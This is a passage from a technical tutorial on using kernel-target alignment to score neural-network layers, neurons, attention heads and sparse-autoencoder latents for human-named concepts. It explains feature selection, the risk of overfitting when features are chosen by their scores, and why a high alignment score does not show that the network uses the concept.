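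KTA requires no training, which saves work and leaves the researcher fewer decisions to make. With 200 inputs and 4,096 entries, a linear classifier can normally fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on held-out data, and it depends on how strongly the researcher penalises large weights. A penalty that suits one layer may not suit the next. KTA uses all the inputs at once and always gives the same result for the same data. However, it is less stable in another respect, because a single neuron with a very large variance can change the order of the layers.

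The main drawback of KTA is that it is less sensitive to concepts that account for only a small part of a layer's variance. It is suitable for scanning many concepts or many versions of a model, but not as the only evidence that a layer lacks a concept. A researcher can score every layer with KTA, then train probes on the highest-scoring layers, the lowest-scoring layers and a few in between. If the probes also do well on the lowest-scoring layers, the KTA curve shows how prominent the concept is in each layer but gives little indication of where the information is available.

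## Ranking neurons, attention heads and learned features

After choosing a layer, a researcher can use KTA to score how well its individual neurons, the outputs of its attention heads, or the learned features (latents) of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) align with the concept. This works for all three because a kernel can be computed from any list of numbers for each input. The score for a set of features also depends on how they correlate with one another, so the features that score highest individually do not always form the highest-scoring set.

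### The score of one feature

A feature here is anything that gives one number per input, such as a neuron's output. Let $\tilde x$ be the column of a feature's centred values over the sample. Its centred Gram matrix is $\tilde x\tilde x^{\mathsf T}$, which has Frobenius norm $\lVert\tilde x\rVert^2$, so

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\tilde x^{\mathsf T}\tilde y)^2}{\lVert\tilde x\rVert^2\,\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2} = r^2$$

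where $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label. Changing the feature's scale or sign makes no difference. The chance level is $1/(n-1)$ for every feature, or 0.005 with 200 inputs.

Ranking single features by KTA gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute value of their correlation with the label, or of the $t$ statistic in a standard two-sample test. KTA adds information beyond these older statistics only when the researcher scores several features together.

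### The score of a set

The dot product of two activations is a sum over features, so the linear kernel of a set is the sum of its features' separate kernels:

$$K = \sum_j x_j x_j^{\mathsf T}$$

After centring, the numerator of the score is the sum of $(\tilde x_j^{\mathsf T}\tilde y)^2$ over the features, with no terms for pairs of features. Pairs enter through the denominator, because the squared norm of the summed kernel is the sum of $(\tilde x_j^{\mathsf T}\tilde x_k)^2$ over all pairs. Let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of feature $j$, $r_j$ its correlation with the label and $\rho_{jk}$ its correlation with feature $k$. Then

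$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 r_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}\sigma_j^2\sigma_k^2\rho_{jk}^2}}$$

This is the population formula for a whole layer, written feature by feature.

Suppose four uncorrelated features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the label. Each feature alone has an alignment of 0.25, and the four together have an alignment of 4 × 0.25 / √4 = 0.5. Yet a linear regression on all four predicts the label exactly, because $R^2$ for uncorrelated features is the sum of their squared correlations with the label, which here is 1.

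| Features | Score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One of the four and any number of exact copies of it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All four | 0.50 | 1 |
| All four and a copy of one of them | 0.47 | 1 |
| All four and an irrelevant feature with variance 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| All four and an irrelevant feature with variance 10 | 0.10 | 1 |

Copying a single feature doesn't change its alignment score, because the copy only multiplies the kernel by a constant, which cancels. In a larger set, a copy changes the score because it gives that feature more weight than the others. Adding an irrelevant feature lowers the score because it increases the denominator without adding to the numerator, and the score falls further the larger the feature's variance.

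### Why combining features can raise the score

In the 2001 paper, Cristianini and colleagues explain the gain from combining kernels. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the alignments of two kernels with the target, the alignment of their sum is

$$\frac{\lVert K_1\rVert_F A_1 + \lVert K_2\rVert_F A_2}{\lVert K_1+K_2\rVert_F}$$

The norm of the sum of two kernels is at most the sum of their norms, and the two are equal only if the kernels are proportional. So if two kernels have the same alignment with the target, adding them raises the alignment unless they are proportional, in which case it stays the same.

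The alignment between two features' centred kernels is their squared correlation, $\rho^2$. If the features have equal variance and the same score, combining them multiplies that score by $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho^2)}$. This factor is 1.41 for uncorrelated features and 1 for identical ones.

The result assumes that all features align equally with the target, which is rarely true in a real layer. Suppose four uncorrelated features of equal variance each score 0.20, for a joint score of 0.40. Adding a fifth uncorrelated feature that scores 0.05 lowers the joint score to 0.38, although $R^2$ rises from 0.80 to 0.85. In general, adding an uncorrelated feature to a set of features with equal scores raises the joint score only if the new feature's score is above a threshold, which is between 41% and 50% of the others' individual score, depending on the size of the set.

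Weighting the features avoids this loss, because the weak feature then adds a little to the joint score instead of lowering it. Cristianini and colleagues split a kernel into its eigenvectors and calculate the weights that maximise alignment. Each weight is proportional to the squared dot product of its eigenvector with the labels. Applying the same rule to the five features, which weights them in proportion to their individual scores, gives a joint score of 0.403.

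### Three ways to select features

**Individual ranking** treats each feature separately:

1. Calculate the squared correlation of each feature with the label.
2. Sort the features and keep the top $k$.

**Greedy addition** takes account of overlap between features:

1. Start with the feature that has the highest individual score.
2. Calculate the score of the current set with each remaining feature added in turn.
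3. Add the feature that gives the highest score.
4. Stop when the set has $k$ features or when no addition raises the score.

Each step takes little computation because the only new denominator term to calculate for each candidate is its dot product with the feature added last. With 100,000 SAE latents and 200 inputs, that takes about 20 million multiplications per step.

**Backward elimination** starts from the full set. Song, Smola and colleagues (2012), in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization*, develop a greedy method that uses HSIC, the unnormalised version of centred KTA, to measure how strongly a set of features depends on the labels. The backward version works as follows:

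1. Start with all features and choose a kernel, such as a Gaussian kernel with a width suited to the data.
2. For each remaining feature, calculate HSIC without it.
3. Remove the features whose absence leaves HSIC highest. Removing a fixed share at a time, such as 10%, is faster than removing one.
4. Adjust the kernel width to the smaller set and repeat until $k$ features remain.

In linear HSIC, no feature's contribution depends on the others, so forward and backward selection give the same result as ranking features individually by squared covariance. Backward elimination is worth the effort only with a nonlinear kernel.

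### Redundant features and interactions

Ranking features individually tends to select near-copies. Suppose features A, B and C have equal variance. A and B each have a correlation of 0.6 with the label and 0.95 with each other, while C has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and none with A or B. Individual ranking selects A and B, which have a joint KTA of 0.37. Adding features greedily by KTA selects A and C, which have a joint KTA of 0.43 and explain 61% of the label's variance instead of 37%. Linear HSIC would select A and B because it lacks the denominator that penalizes overlap.

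Ranking features individually also misses those that matter only in combination. An example is the exclusive-or concept from the four film reviews, "positive and long, or negative and short". Suppose one neuron outputs sentiment, a second outputs length and a third outputs an unrelated property, each as +1 or −1 with all eight combinations equally common. The table gives the population HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

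| Neurons in the set | HSIC for the exclusive-or concept |
|---|---|
| Any one neuron | 0 |
| Sentiment and length | 0.187 |
| Sentiment and the unrelated property | 0 |
| All three | 0.106 |

Greedy addition has no basis for its first choice, since every neuron scores 0 alone. Backward elimination starts with all three neurons. Removing the unrelated one raises HSIC to 0.187, whereas removing either of the others reduces it to 0, so the method keeps the correct pair. This advantage may disappear in a layer with thousands of neurons, because the Gaussian kernel computes similarity from all of them at once, so two relevant neurons hardly affect it.

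All three methods can miss some useful features when the kernel is linear. In the earlier example of two neurons that share noise, a perfect probe needs the second neuron, but that neuron scores 0 alone and lowers the joint score. A researcher who wants the set of features that best predicts the concept should select it using a probe's held-out accuracy.

### Why selection and evaluation need separate data

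Choosing the highest-scoring of many features favors those that fit the sample by chance. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents that are unrelated to sentiment and have independent, roughly normal values. With 200 reviews, the best latent will typically score about 0.08, or 16 times the chance level for a single feature. The best 16 latents together will score about 0.23, but only about 0.02 on 200 new reviews.

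Debiasing does not solve this problem, because it corrects the average score only for a feature chosen in advance, and the top-ranked feature is chosen by its score. The same problem occurred in the 2001 paper's breast cancer experiment, where the gain in alignment on the labelled part of the data did not carry over to the rest.

The simplest safeguard is to divide the inputs into three parts. The researcher selects features on the first, chooses the number of features on the second and reports the score on the third. If there are too few inputs to divide, a shuffled-label baseline can help, provided that the researcher repeats the whole selection for each shuffle, as in the test for the best layer.

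The selected features may not be the only good ones, even if they score highly on new data. Repeating the selection on random halves of the inputs shows which features recur. When several features are nearly identical, each repeat may select a different one, so the researcher should report the whole group.

### Neurons and attention heads

Rotating a layer's activations can change the scores of its neurons but not the score of the whole layer. Suppose a layer has four neurons of equal variance, one of which outputs the concept while the others output unrelated properties. That neuron scores 1 and the whole layer scores 0.5. A suitable rotation spreads the concept evenly over the four neurons, which gives the four features in the first example, each scoring 0.25. The rotation preserves the information in the layer, so a layer can have a strong direction for the concept even if every neuron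 scores low.

This matters most for the residual stream, whose entries (called channels) need not correspond to meaningful properties. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, that probes on a few selected channels of Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 scored only 0.65, and that all their SAEs did significantly better with the same number of latents. MLP neurons are a more promising target because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used small probes to find MLP neurons that respond to particular contexts.

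An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer's attention step. Its output is a vector, so a researcher scores the vector's components together, using the Gram matrix of that head's output alone. The output should be the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. A weight matrix produces this vector from a shorter one inside the head, and the transformation can change the dot products.

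The kernel of the whole attention step is not the sum of the heads' kernels. The heads add their outputs in the same space, so if $X_h$ is the table of outputs for head $h$, the Gram matrix of the total is

$$\sum_h X_hX_h^{\mathsf T} + \sum_{h\ne h'} X_hX_{h'}^{\mathsf T}$$

The second sum contains the cross terms, which come from similarities between the outputs of different heads. Suppose one head writes the sentiment value in some direction and another writes its negative in the same direction. Each head scores 1, but their outputs cancel when added. Ranking heads individually therefore shows which heads carry the concept, but not how much of it reaches the residual stream.

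### SAE latents

An SAE turns an activation into a long list of latent values, most of them zero. Each latent has a decoder vector, which is its direction in the layer's activation space. To reconstruct the activation, the SAE multiplies each latent's value by its decoder vector and adds the results to a constant.

The scale of a latent is arbitrary, because doubling its values and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change the latent's own score, but it doubles its covariance with the label and quadruples its variance, so the latent has more weight in a set. Giving all decoder vectors length 1 fixes the scale, and Karvonen and colleagues describe this as part of the standard training method. A latent's value is then the length of its contribution to the layer.

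Latents that rarely fire score low even when they fire only on examples of the concept. In a balanced sample of reviews, a latent that outputs 1 for a tenth of the positive reviews and 0 for all others scores 0.053. Such latents are common because of feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several specialised latents. If ten of them each cover a different tenth of the positive reviews, their sum recovers the label exactly, but the set scores only 0.16 when they are kept as separate features.

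Mapping the latents back into the layer can change this result. Let $\tilde h_j$ be the centred values of latent $j$ and $w_j$ its decoder vector. The centred Gram matrix of the reconstruction from a set of latents is

$$\sum_{j,k} (w_j\cdot w_k)\,\tilde h_j\tilde h_k^{\mathsf T}$$

If the decoder vectors have length 1, the terms with $j = k$ give the kernel of the latents. The cross terms vanish only if the decoder vectors are at right angles, and the vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other when an SAE has more latents than the layer has dimensions. In the example with ten latents, the score in the layer is 0.16 if the decoder vectors are at right angles, 0.88 if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and 1 if all ten are identical. The score in latent space does not depend on these similarities, so a researcher should state which of the two scores they calculated.

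A related problem is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. In a balanced sample, those misses would lower the score of an otherwise perfect on-off latent from 1 to 0.90.

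*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) addresses splitting by searching for a small group of latents that together match a human annotation of images. It turns each latent into an on-off variable and compares it with the annotation using standard measures of agreement between binary variables. The KTA of a single on-off latent is the square of one such measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, but the paper does not use KTA to choose the group. High recall matters less for a single latent in this method because other latents in the group can cover the remaining images.

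### Selecting latents by difference in means

SAE studies usually average each latent separately over the positive and negative examples, then keep the $k$ latents with the largest absolute difference between the two means. A latent's covariance with the label is $2p(1-p)$ times this difference, and the factor is the same for every latent, so this method gives the same ranking as linear HSIC, which is unnormalised KTA. The studies do not describe their method this way, and no published study appears to select SAE latents by KTA itself.

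The remaining difference is that KTA divides by the latent's variance. Suppose one latent has class averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 5 within each class, while a second has averages 1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first ranks higher by mean difference, but the second ranks higher by KTA, with a score of 0.50 against 0.04. The mean difference is more suitable for finding latents that move the activation furthest, and KTA for finding those that separate the classes most cleanly. Karvonen and colleagues chose the mean difference because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it selected features for a small probe about as well as more complex methods did.

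The sparse-probing test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) uses 35 two-class tasks from five data sets, which cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the test averages the latents over the tokens of each text and selects the 1, 2 or 5 latents whose means differ most between the two classes. It then trains a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on 4,000 examples and measures its accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples. Different types of SAE scored within a narrow range, so the test is weaker as a guide to choosing an SAE than as evidence that latents are more useful than single channels.

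Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on selected latents with probes on the whole layer. They assembled 113 two-class data sets and took the activation at the last token of each text, mainly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes in the training data, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier that used the original activations.

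Their main comparison imitates a practitioner who can choose among several methods. For each data set, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve performance when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression on the original activations.

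Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they used test results to choose the SAEs and the number of latents. This slight leak favours the SAE probes, so it cannot explain the probes' poor results. However, they chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have biased the comparison against SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, where they used layer 16, SAE probes again brought no improvement on average.

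The two studies are compatible. A few latents encode more of a concept than a few channels do, but selecting latents discards information that a probe on the whole layer can use. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, performance rose with the number of latents on almost every data set.

They also found high-ranking latents that had little to do with the concept. In a data set of human-written and AI-written texts, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 while firing mostly on full stops and other punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Another, for the phrase "living room", had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. KTA would probably also rank both latents highly, since they separate the classes well in the original data. Reading the texts on which a latent fires and testing it on differently worded texts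 can reveal such latents.

Faulty labels can also lower a score. On CoLA, a data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent that appeared to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On sentences that appeared mislabelled, the latent did better than probes trained on the original labels. If the errors were random and the classes balanced, a 25% error rate would reduce every feature's population score to a quarter of its true value without changing the ranking. Systematic errors could also change the ranking.

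## Why a high score does not by itself show use

The score depends only on activations and labels, whereas use also depends on what later layers do. The network computes $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the layer's activation for input $x$ and $g$ is all the computation after that layer. Changing $g$ can make the output depend on the concept or stop it from doing so, but the score stays the same because $h$ and the labels do not change. The same argument applies to a probe's accuracy and to KTA with any kernel that compares only activations.

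### Two small networks

Suppose a network receives two inputs, $y$ and $z$. Each is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The hidden layer multiplies each input by a fixed number, and the output is a weighted sum of the two hidden neurons.

| | Hidden layer | Output weights | Output | Score for $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | $(2y, z)$ | (0, 1) | $z$ | 0.970 |
| Network 2 | $(0.1y, z)$ | (10, 0) | $y$ | 0.010 |

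Network 1 is the earlier case in which the next layer ignores layer B's first neuron. In network 2, $y$ determines the output, yet the score is almost zero. With 200 inputs the chance level is 0.005, and the shuffled scores vary so much that a result of 0.010 would be hard to distinguish from chance. No threshold on the score can separate used from unused concepts, because the unused concept in network 1 scores higher than the used concept in network 2.

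### Rescaling a neuron without changing the function

Network 2 is one of a family of networks that compute the same function. If the first neuron outputs $ay$ and has an outgoing weight of $1/a$, the network outputs $y$ for any positive $a$. The score is $a^2/\sqrt{a^4+1}$, which is 0.010 for $a = 0.1$, 0.707 for $a = 1$ and 0.970 for $a = 2$. The score can therefore take any value between 0 and 1 while the function stays the same.

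Networks with ReLU neurons allow the same change. A ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. Dividing the outgoing weights by the same number cancels the effect on later layers. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that such rescaling can arbitrarily change a ranking of neurons by variance. Rescaling can also change a ranking of layers by KTA, since a researcher can rescale each layer separately.

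Some other changes that preserve the function do not affect the score. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists reordering the neurons alongside rescaling them, and reordering does not change the dot products from which the score is computed.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* also identifies a quantity that rescaling does not change, which is a neuron's variance times the squared length of its outgoing weight vector. This suggests correcting KTA by multiplying each neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector before computing the kernel. The corrected score for $y$ is 0 in network 1 and 1 in network 2, as it should be. However, the correction accounts for only one further step. A later layer may discard what it receives, and the contributions of two neurons may cancel.

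*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states the rescaling result for networks without normalisation layers, but transformers have these layers. In many language models, each attention step and each MLP first divides the residual stream by its root mean square. Enlarging one channel increases this divisor by a different amount for each input, so no fixed change to the later weights can compensate exactly. The weights can still compensate for a rotation. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) describes QuaRot, a method that rotates the residual stream and absorbs the rotation into the neighbouring weights. However, rotating a layer does not change its linear score.

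Normalisation still allows rescaling that almost preserves the network's function. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 uncorrelated channels of variance 1, and one of them carries the concept. Tripling that channel's values increases the normalisation divisor by only about 0.1%, but raises the score from 0.016 to 0.139. Rescaling that preserves the function exactly is also possible inside an attention head, where there is usually no normalisation between the head's internal vector and the matrix that maps it to the residual stream.

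### Variance and computational role in trained networks

Training might never produce networks as lopsided as these. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to predict several unrelated features of an input, each through its own output. In one experiment, the input was a list of 32 binary values. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to predict both perfectly on held-out data.

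Both features have the same role in the last hidden layer, since a linear readout uses each to produce one output. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. Each percentage is the share of variance between the classes, which is KTA with the nuclear norm. The standard score would also be about ten times higher for the easy feature, because its denominator is the same for every concept in a layer. The network used both features, since adding or subtracting a feature's mean difference flipped the answer for that feature without affecting the other.

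The order of learning explained part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. They also found that the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A concept's score can therefore rise during training without any change in how accurately the network outputs the concept.

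Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with different intermediate results. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant inputs. When they did, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. So a low score for a complex concept may mean that the layer represents the concept's components more strongly than the concept itself.

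Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. Class balance accounts for some of this difference. For a fixed mean difference, the variance a feature produces is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs that contain the feature. A feature present in 10% of inputs therefore produces 36% as much variance as one present in half of them.

The bias towards simple features has exceptions. Residual networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of single objects represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. Some small networks developed a slight bias towards the hard feature when trained with both the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. A standard correction for complexity therefore can't turn a score into a measure of importance.

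*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* cites related evidence from Hayne and colleagues (2024), who found that common similarity measures can correspond more closely to what a linear readout could extract than to what the network uses.

### One function, many Gram matrices

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the hidden layer of a linear network $W_2W_1x$ can vary without changing the network's function. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. The hidden layer may also carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel or ignore them. Together, these freedoms allow the hidden layer to have almost any Gram matrix. In one example, the hidden activations of a network that had solved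 its task formed the shape of an elephant.

Two kinds of solution are much more restricted, because the training data completely determine their Gram matrix. One minimises the total size of the hidden activations and output weights, and the other minimises the total size of all weights. Their KTA scores follow from formulas that Braun and colleagues derive. If such a network has one output and fits balanced labels exactly, its hidden layer's Gram matrix is proportional to $yy^{\mathsf T}$, so the score is 1. If a network that minimises activations and output weights has two uncorrelated outputs of equal size, each scores 0.707, and a concept unrelated to both scores 0. In these networks, a positive population score does mean that the concept is related to the output.

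Braun and colleagues then looked for conditions that would favour such solutions. They found that robustness to noise in the weights requires them, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. In the rescaled neuron, noise in the outgoing weight adds an error proportional to $a^2$ and noise in the incoming weights adds one proportional to $1/a^2$, so very large and very small values of $a$ both increase the error. Weight noise also makes an unused neuron a source of error, because it can give the neuron a nonzero outgoing weight. Making network 1 as robust as possible to weight noise would remove $y$ from the hidden layer.

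Nonlinear networks can also change how they represent inputs without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Its Gram matrix initially reflected the ten digit classes. They then changed the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted class. Other changes, such as rescaling neurons or adding unused ones, could also hide the class structure while preserving the network's function exactly. When the researchers added noise to the weights, networks with rescaled, unused or duplicate neurons lost accuracy faster than the original.

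### What would support an inference to use

The results on weight noise support one argument for treating a high score as a sign of use. If training favours small weights or robust solutions, it should amplify what the task needs and shrink the rest. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may have such a preference. The argument needs three further premises:

- Predicting the training targets requires the concept.
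- Training removed information that the network does not need, instead of leaving it in place.
- The labels do not follow some other property that the network uses.

These three premises are plausible for an image classifier and its own classes, but less plausible for sentiment in a language model, because the model's training rewards many properties that matter at different points in a text. Even if all three hold, the results of Lampinen and colleagues show that a concept with a higher score does not necessarily affect the output more.

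A high score is better evidence of what a new classifier would use than of what the network itself uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of finished networks, using a label that an easy and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, which had the larger variance.

A second argument concerns the layer just before the output, where a simple readout has little scope to avoid a dominant concept. Let $B = p(1-p)\lVert d\rVert^2$ be the variance that the concept produces in the layer. Consider a linear readout that ignores the concept, meaning that its weights are at right angles to the mean difference. If the weights have length 1, let $v$ be the variance of its output. Since $\lVert S\rVert_F^2$ is at least $B^2 + v^2$, a layer with score $s$ satisfies

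$$v \le B\sqrt{\frac{1}{s^2}-1}$$

At a score of 0.970, $v$ is at most a quarter of $B$, so a readout that ignores the concept needs weights at least twice as long as those of a readout along the mean difference to produce an output with the same variance. At a score of 0.999, they must be 4.7 times as long. At a score of exactly 1, any linear output that varies must follow the concept.

This argument works only if the output is linear, takes input only from this layer, and there is reason to think its weights are small. The score must also be very high, because the inequality places no useful limit on the weights for scores of 0.707 or below. Network 1 satisfies the inequality without using $y$, since a weight of 1 on $z$ is enough to produce its output.

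Even without the score, a researcher can sometimes show that information passes through a layer. If a network's output indicates a concept accurately on varied new inputs, and every path from input to output runs through the layer, the layer must transmit the information that makes this accuracy possible. This reasoning relies on the network's behaviour and structure, so it works just as well for network 2, where the score is 0.010.

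### Alignment with the model's own outputs

One way to account for later computation is to replace the concept's labels with the model's outputs. For a single output, the target kernel for two inputs is the product of their centred outputs. For a language model, it could be the dot product of their centred vectors of next-token scores.

In network 1, the hidden layer's alignment is 0.970 with the labels $y$ but 0.243 with the output. This difference is a warning that the layer's dominant concept does not drive the output. But in network 2, alignment with the output is still only 0.010, because the output depends on a direction with little variance.

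The researcher can also compare the output kernel directly with the label kernel. For a single output, this alignment is the squared correlation between output and concept, which is 0 in network 1 and 1 in network 2. It gives the right answer for both, but it does not involve the hidden layer, so it cannot show where the network encodes the concept. A confounding property such as review length can also raise it, because it is still a correlation.

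### Tangent kernels

A tangent kernel compares two inputs by how the network's output for each would respond to small changes in the weights. The gradient for an input lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes, and the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs' gradients. Early weights affect the output only through later layers, so the kernel also depends on what those later layers compute.

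*Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, by Lou, Mingard and colleagues, shows that each entry of the tangent kernel for a single layer's weights is the product of two similarities between a pair of inputs. The forward similarity is the dot product of the two inputs' activations entering the layer. The backward similarity is the dot product of the output's gradients for the two inputs, taken with respect to the values that the layer's weights produce.

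However, a gradient measures how the output would change if a weight changed, which can differ from what the network does now. In network 1, the first neuron's outgoing weight is zero, but the gradient for that weight is $2y$, because the output would start to depend on $y$ if the weight increased. Including the gradients for the hidden layer's weights gives a tangent kernel of $5yy' + 2zz'$, where $y'$ and $z'$ belong to the second input. This calculation treats the hidden layer as a full matrix of weights, some of them zero.

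| Alignment between | Network 1, $y$ unused | Network 2, $y$ used |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer and $y$ | 0.970 | 0.010 |
| Hidden layer and output | 0.243 | 0.010 |
| Output and $y$ | 0 | 1 |
| Tangent kernel and $y$ | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The tangent kernel detects the small but important signal in network 2, but its alignment is higher with the unused concept than with the used one. In network 2, its alignment with $z$ is 0.71, even though the output does not depend on $z$.

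### Layer profiles from tangent kernels

Lou and colleagues measured how well each layer's tangent kernel aligned with the class labels. In fully connected networks trained on image data sets, alignment usually peaked at a hidden layer and was lowest near the input and output. Canatar and Pehlevan measured activation kernels instead and found that they aligned most closely with the classes in the last layer. The results do not conflict, because the networks and kernels differ, but they show that the "most aligned layer" depends on the kernel.

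Lou and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between the two similarities. In very wide, untrained ReLU networks, random weights gradually make the similarities less informative about the inputs. For layer $l$ in a network of depth $L$, the forward loss of information is proportional to $1/l^2$ and the backward loss to $(l/L)^3$ when $l$ is much smaller than $L$. A smaller value means a kernel closer to a constant, so more information is lost. Setting the two equal gives $l^5 \propto L^3$, so the balance point grows as $L^{3/5}$. The peaks in trained networks of different depths followed this rule closely.

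The derivation covers only untrained networks. The claim that alignment peaks at the balance point after training is a hypothesis, which the experiments support for fully connected networks. In two image classifiers with other designs, the peak was elsewhere, in the middle layers of VGG19 and very near the end of ResNet18. Changing the learning rate or batch size also moved the peak. The derivation does not involve the labels, so if the hypothesis is right, the position of the peak partly reflects how signals travel through the network. That position would then be weak evidence about where the network uses a particular concept.

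### Why training raises tangent-kernel alignment

Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, explain why alignment with the training labels increases. They begin with a simplified model in which the kernel changes in whatever way most rapidly reduces the next step's error. Let $\Delta$ be the column of differences between outputs and labels. In this model, $K + \gamma\Delta\Delta^{\mathsf T}$ stays constant, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the kernel can change. If the outputs start at zero, $\Delta\Delta^{\mathsf T}$ starts as $yy^{\mathsf T}$ and vanishes when the network has fitted the labels. The final kernel is therefore

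$$K_\infty = K_0 + \gamma\,yy^{\mathsf T}$$

where $K_0$ is the initial kernel. For linear networks with $L$ hidden layers and small initial weights, they derive a final kernel proportional to $K_0 + L\,yy^{\mathsf T}$, so deeper networks should align more strongly. Their experiments with ReLU networks on MNIST agreed.

This theory supports the idea that training amplifies directions relevant to the task, but it also predicts alignment with concepts the network ignores. If a linear network with one hidden layer receives $y$ and $z$ and learns to output only $y$, its trained hidden layer has no information about $z$. The formula still gives a tangent-kernel alignment of 0.447 for $z$, compared with 0.894 for $y$, because the term $K_0$ keeps the similarities of the raw inputs.

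For networks with several outputs, Shan and Bordelon calculated a separate tangent kernel for each output. In ReLU networks, each kernel aligned more with its own output's target than with the others, a pattern they call kernel specialisation. This brings the measure closer to showing whether a particular output uses a particular class. But the separation is incomplete because, in their approximate theory, the part of the kernel responsible for specialisation also grows towards other targets, about half as fast as towards its own output's target. The theory also assumes squared-error loss and describes only the training data.

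Canatar and Pehlevan tracked the tangent kernel of a network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 10,000 MNIST images. They added up the kernels for the ten outputs and compared the total with the correct labels and with the network's own outputs. Alignment with the labels increased towards its maximum during training, and test accuracy reached almost 95%. The experiment cannot separate encoding from use, because a network that has learned its training labels produces outputs that closely match them. Canatar and Pehlevan also found that one term of the tangent kernel, the kernel of the last hidden layer's activations, seemed to dominate the result. The tangent kernel may therefore have added little to the ordinary layer score in this case.

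*Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025) gives a clearer example of alignment without use. It examines a small network trained on modular arithmetic, where the task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. After training, the leading eigenvectors of the network's tangent kernel match periodic functions that the network is known to use. Some of these matches already exist before training, when the network cannot yet do the task. Matches with periodic functions of the sum and difference of the two numbers appear later, around the time the network starts to answer new problems correctly. The study does not cover transformers.

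### Measuring sensitivity to one concept

Tangent kernels describe how the output responds to changes in the weights, but whether a network uses a concept depends on how the output responds when the concept changes and the weights stay fixed. A more direct measure of use is the dot product of the output's gradient with respect to the layer's activation and the mean difference $d$. For a linear readout with weights $w$, this is $w^{\mathsf T}d$. For $y$, it equals 0 in network 1 and 2 in network 2, which is the amount the output changes when $y$ goes from −1 to +1. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this measure because the neuron's weight and mean difference change by reciprocal factors.

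In a nonlinear network, the gradient predicts only the effect of a small change in the activations, and it can differ from one input to the next. To measure the effect of a larger change, a researcher has to alter the activations and run the rest of the network. The mean difference may also include other properties that correlate with the labels.

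## What intervention experiments show

Researchers have used interventions to test claims based on probes since at least 2021. That year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the directions that a probe reads, and Ravichander and colleagues examined whether a probe's accuracy implies that the probed property matters for the model's task.

No published study appears to rank a language model's layers by KTA for a human-named concept and then intervene on them. The closest experiments start from probes, attention heads or sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, so we can only infer what their results imply for KTA.

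### Four kinds of intervention

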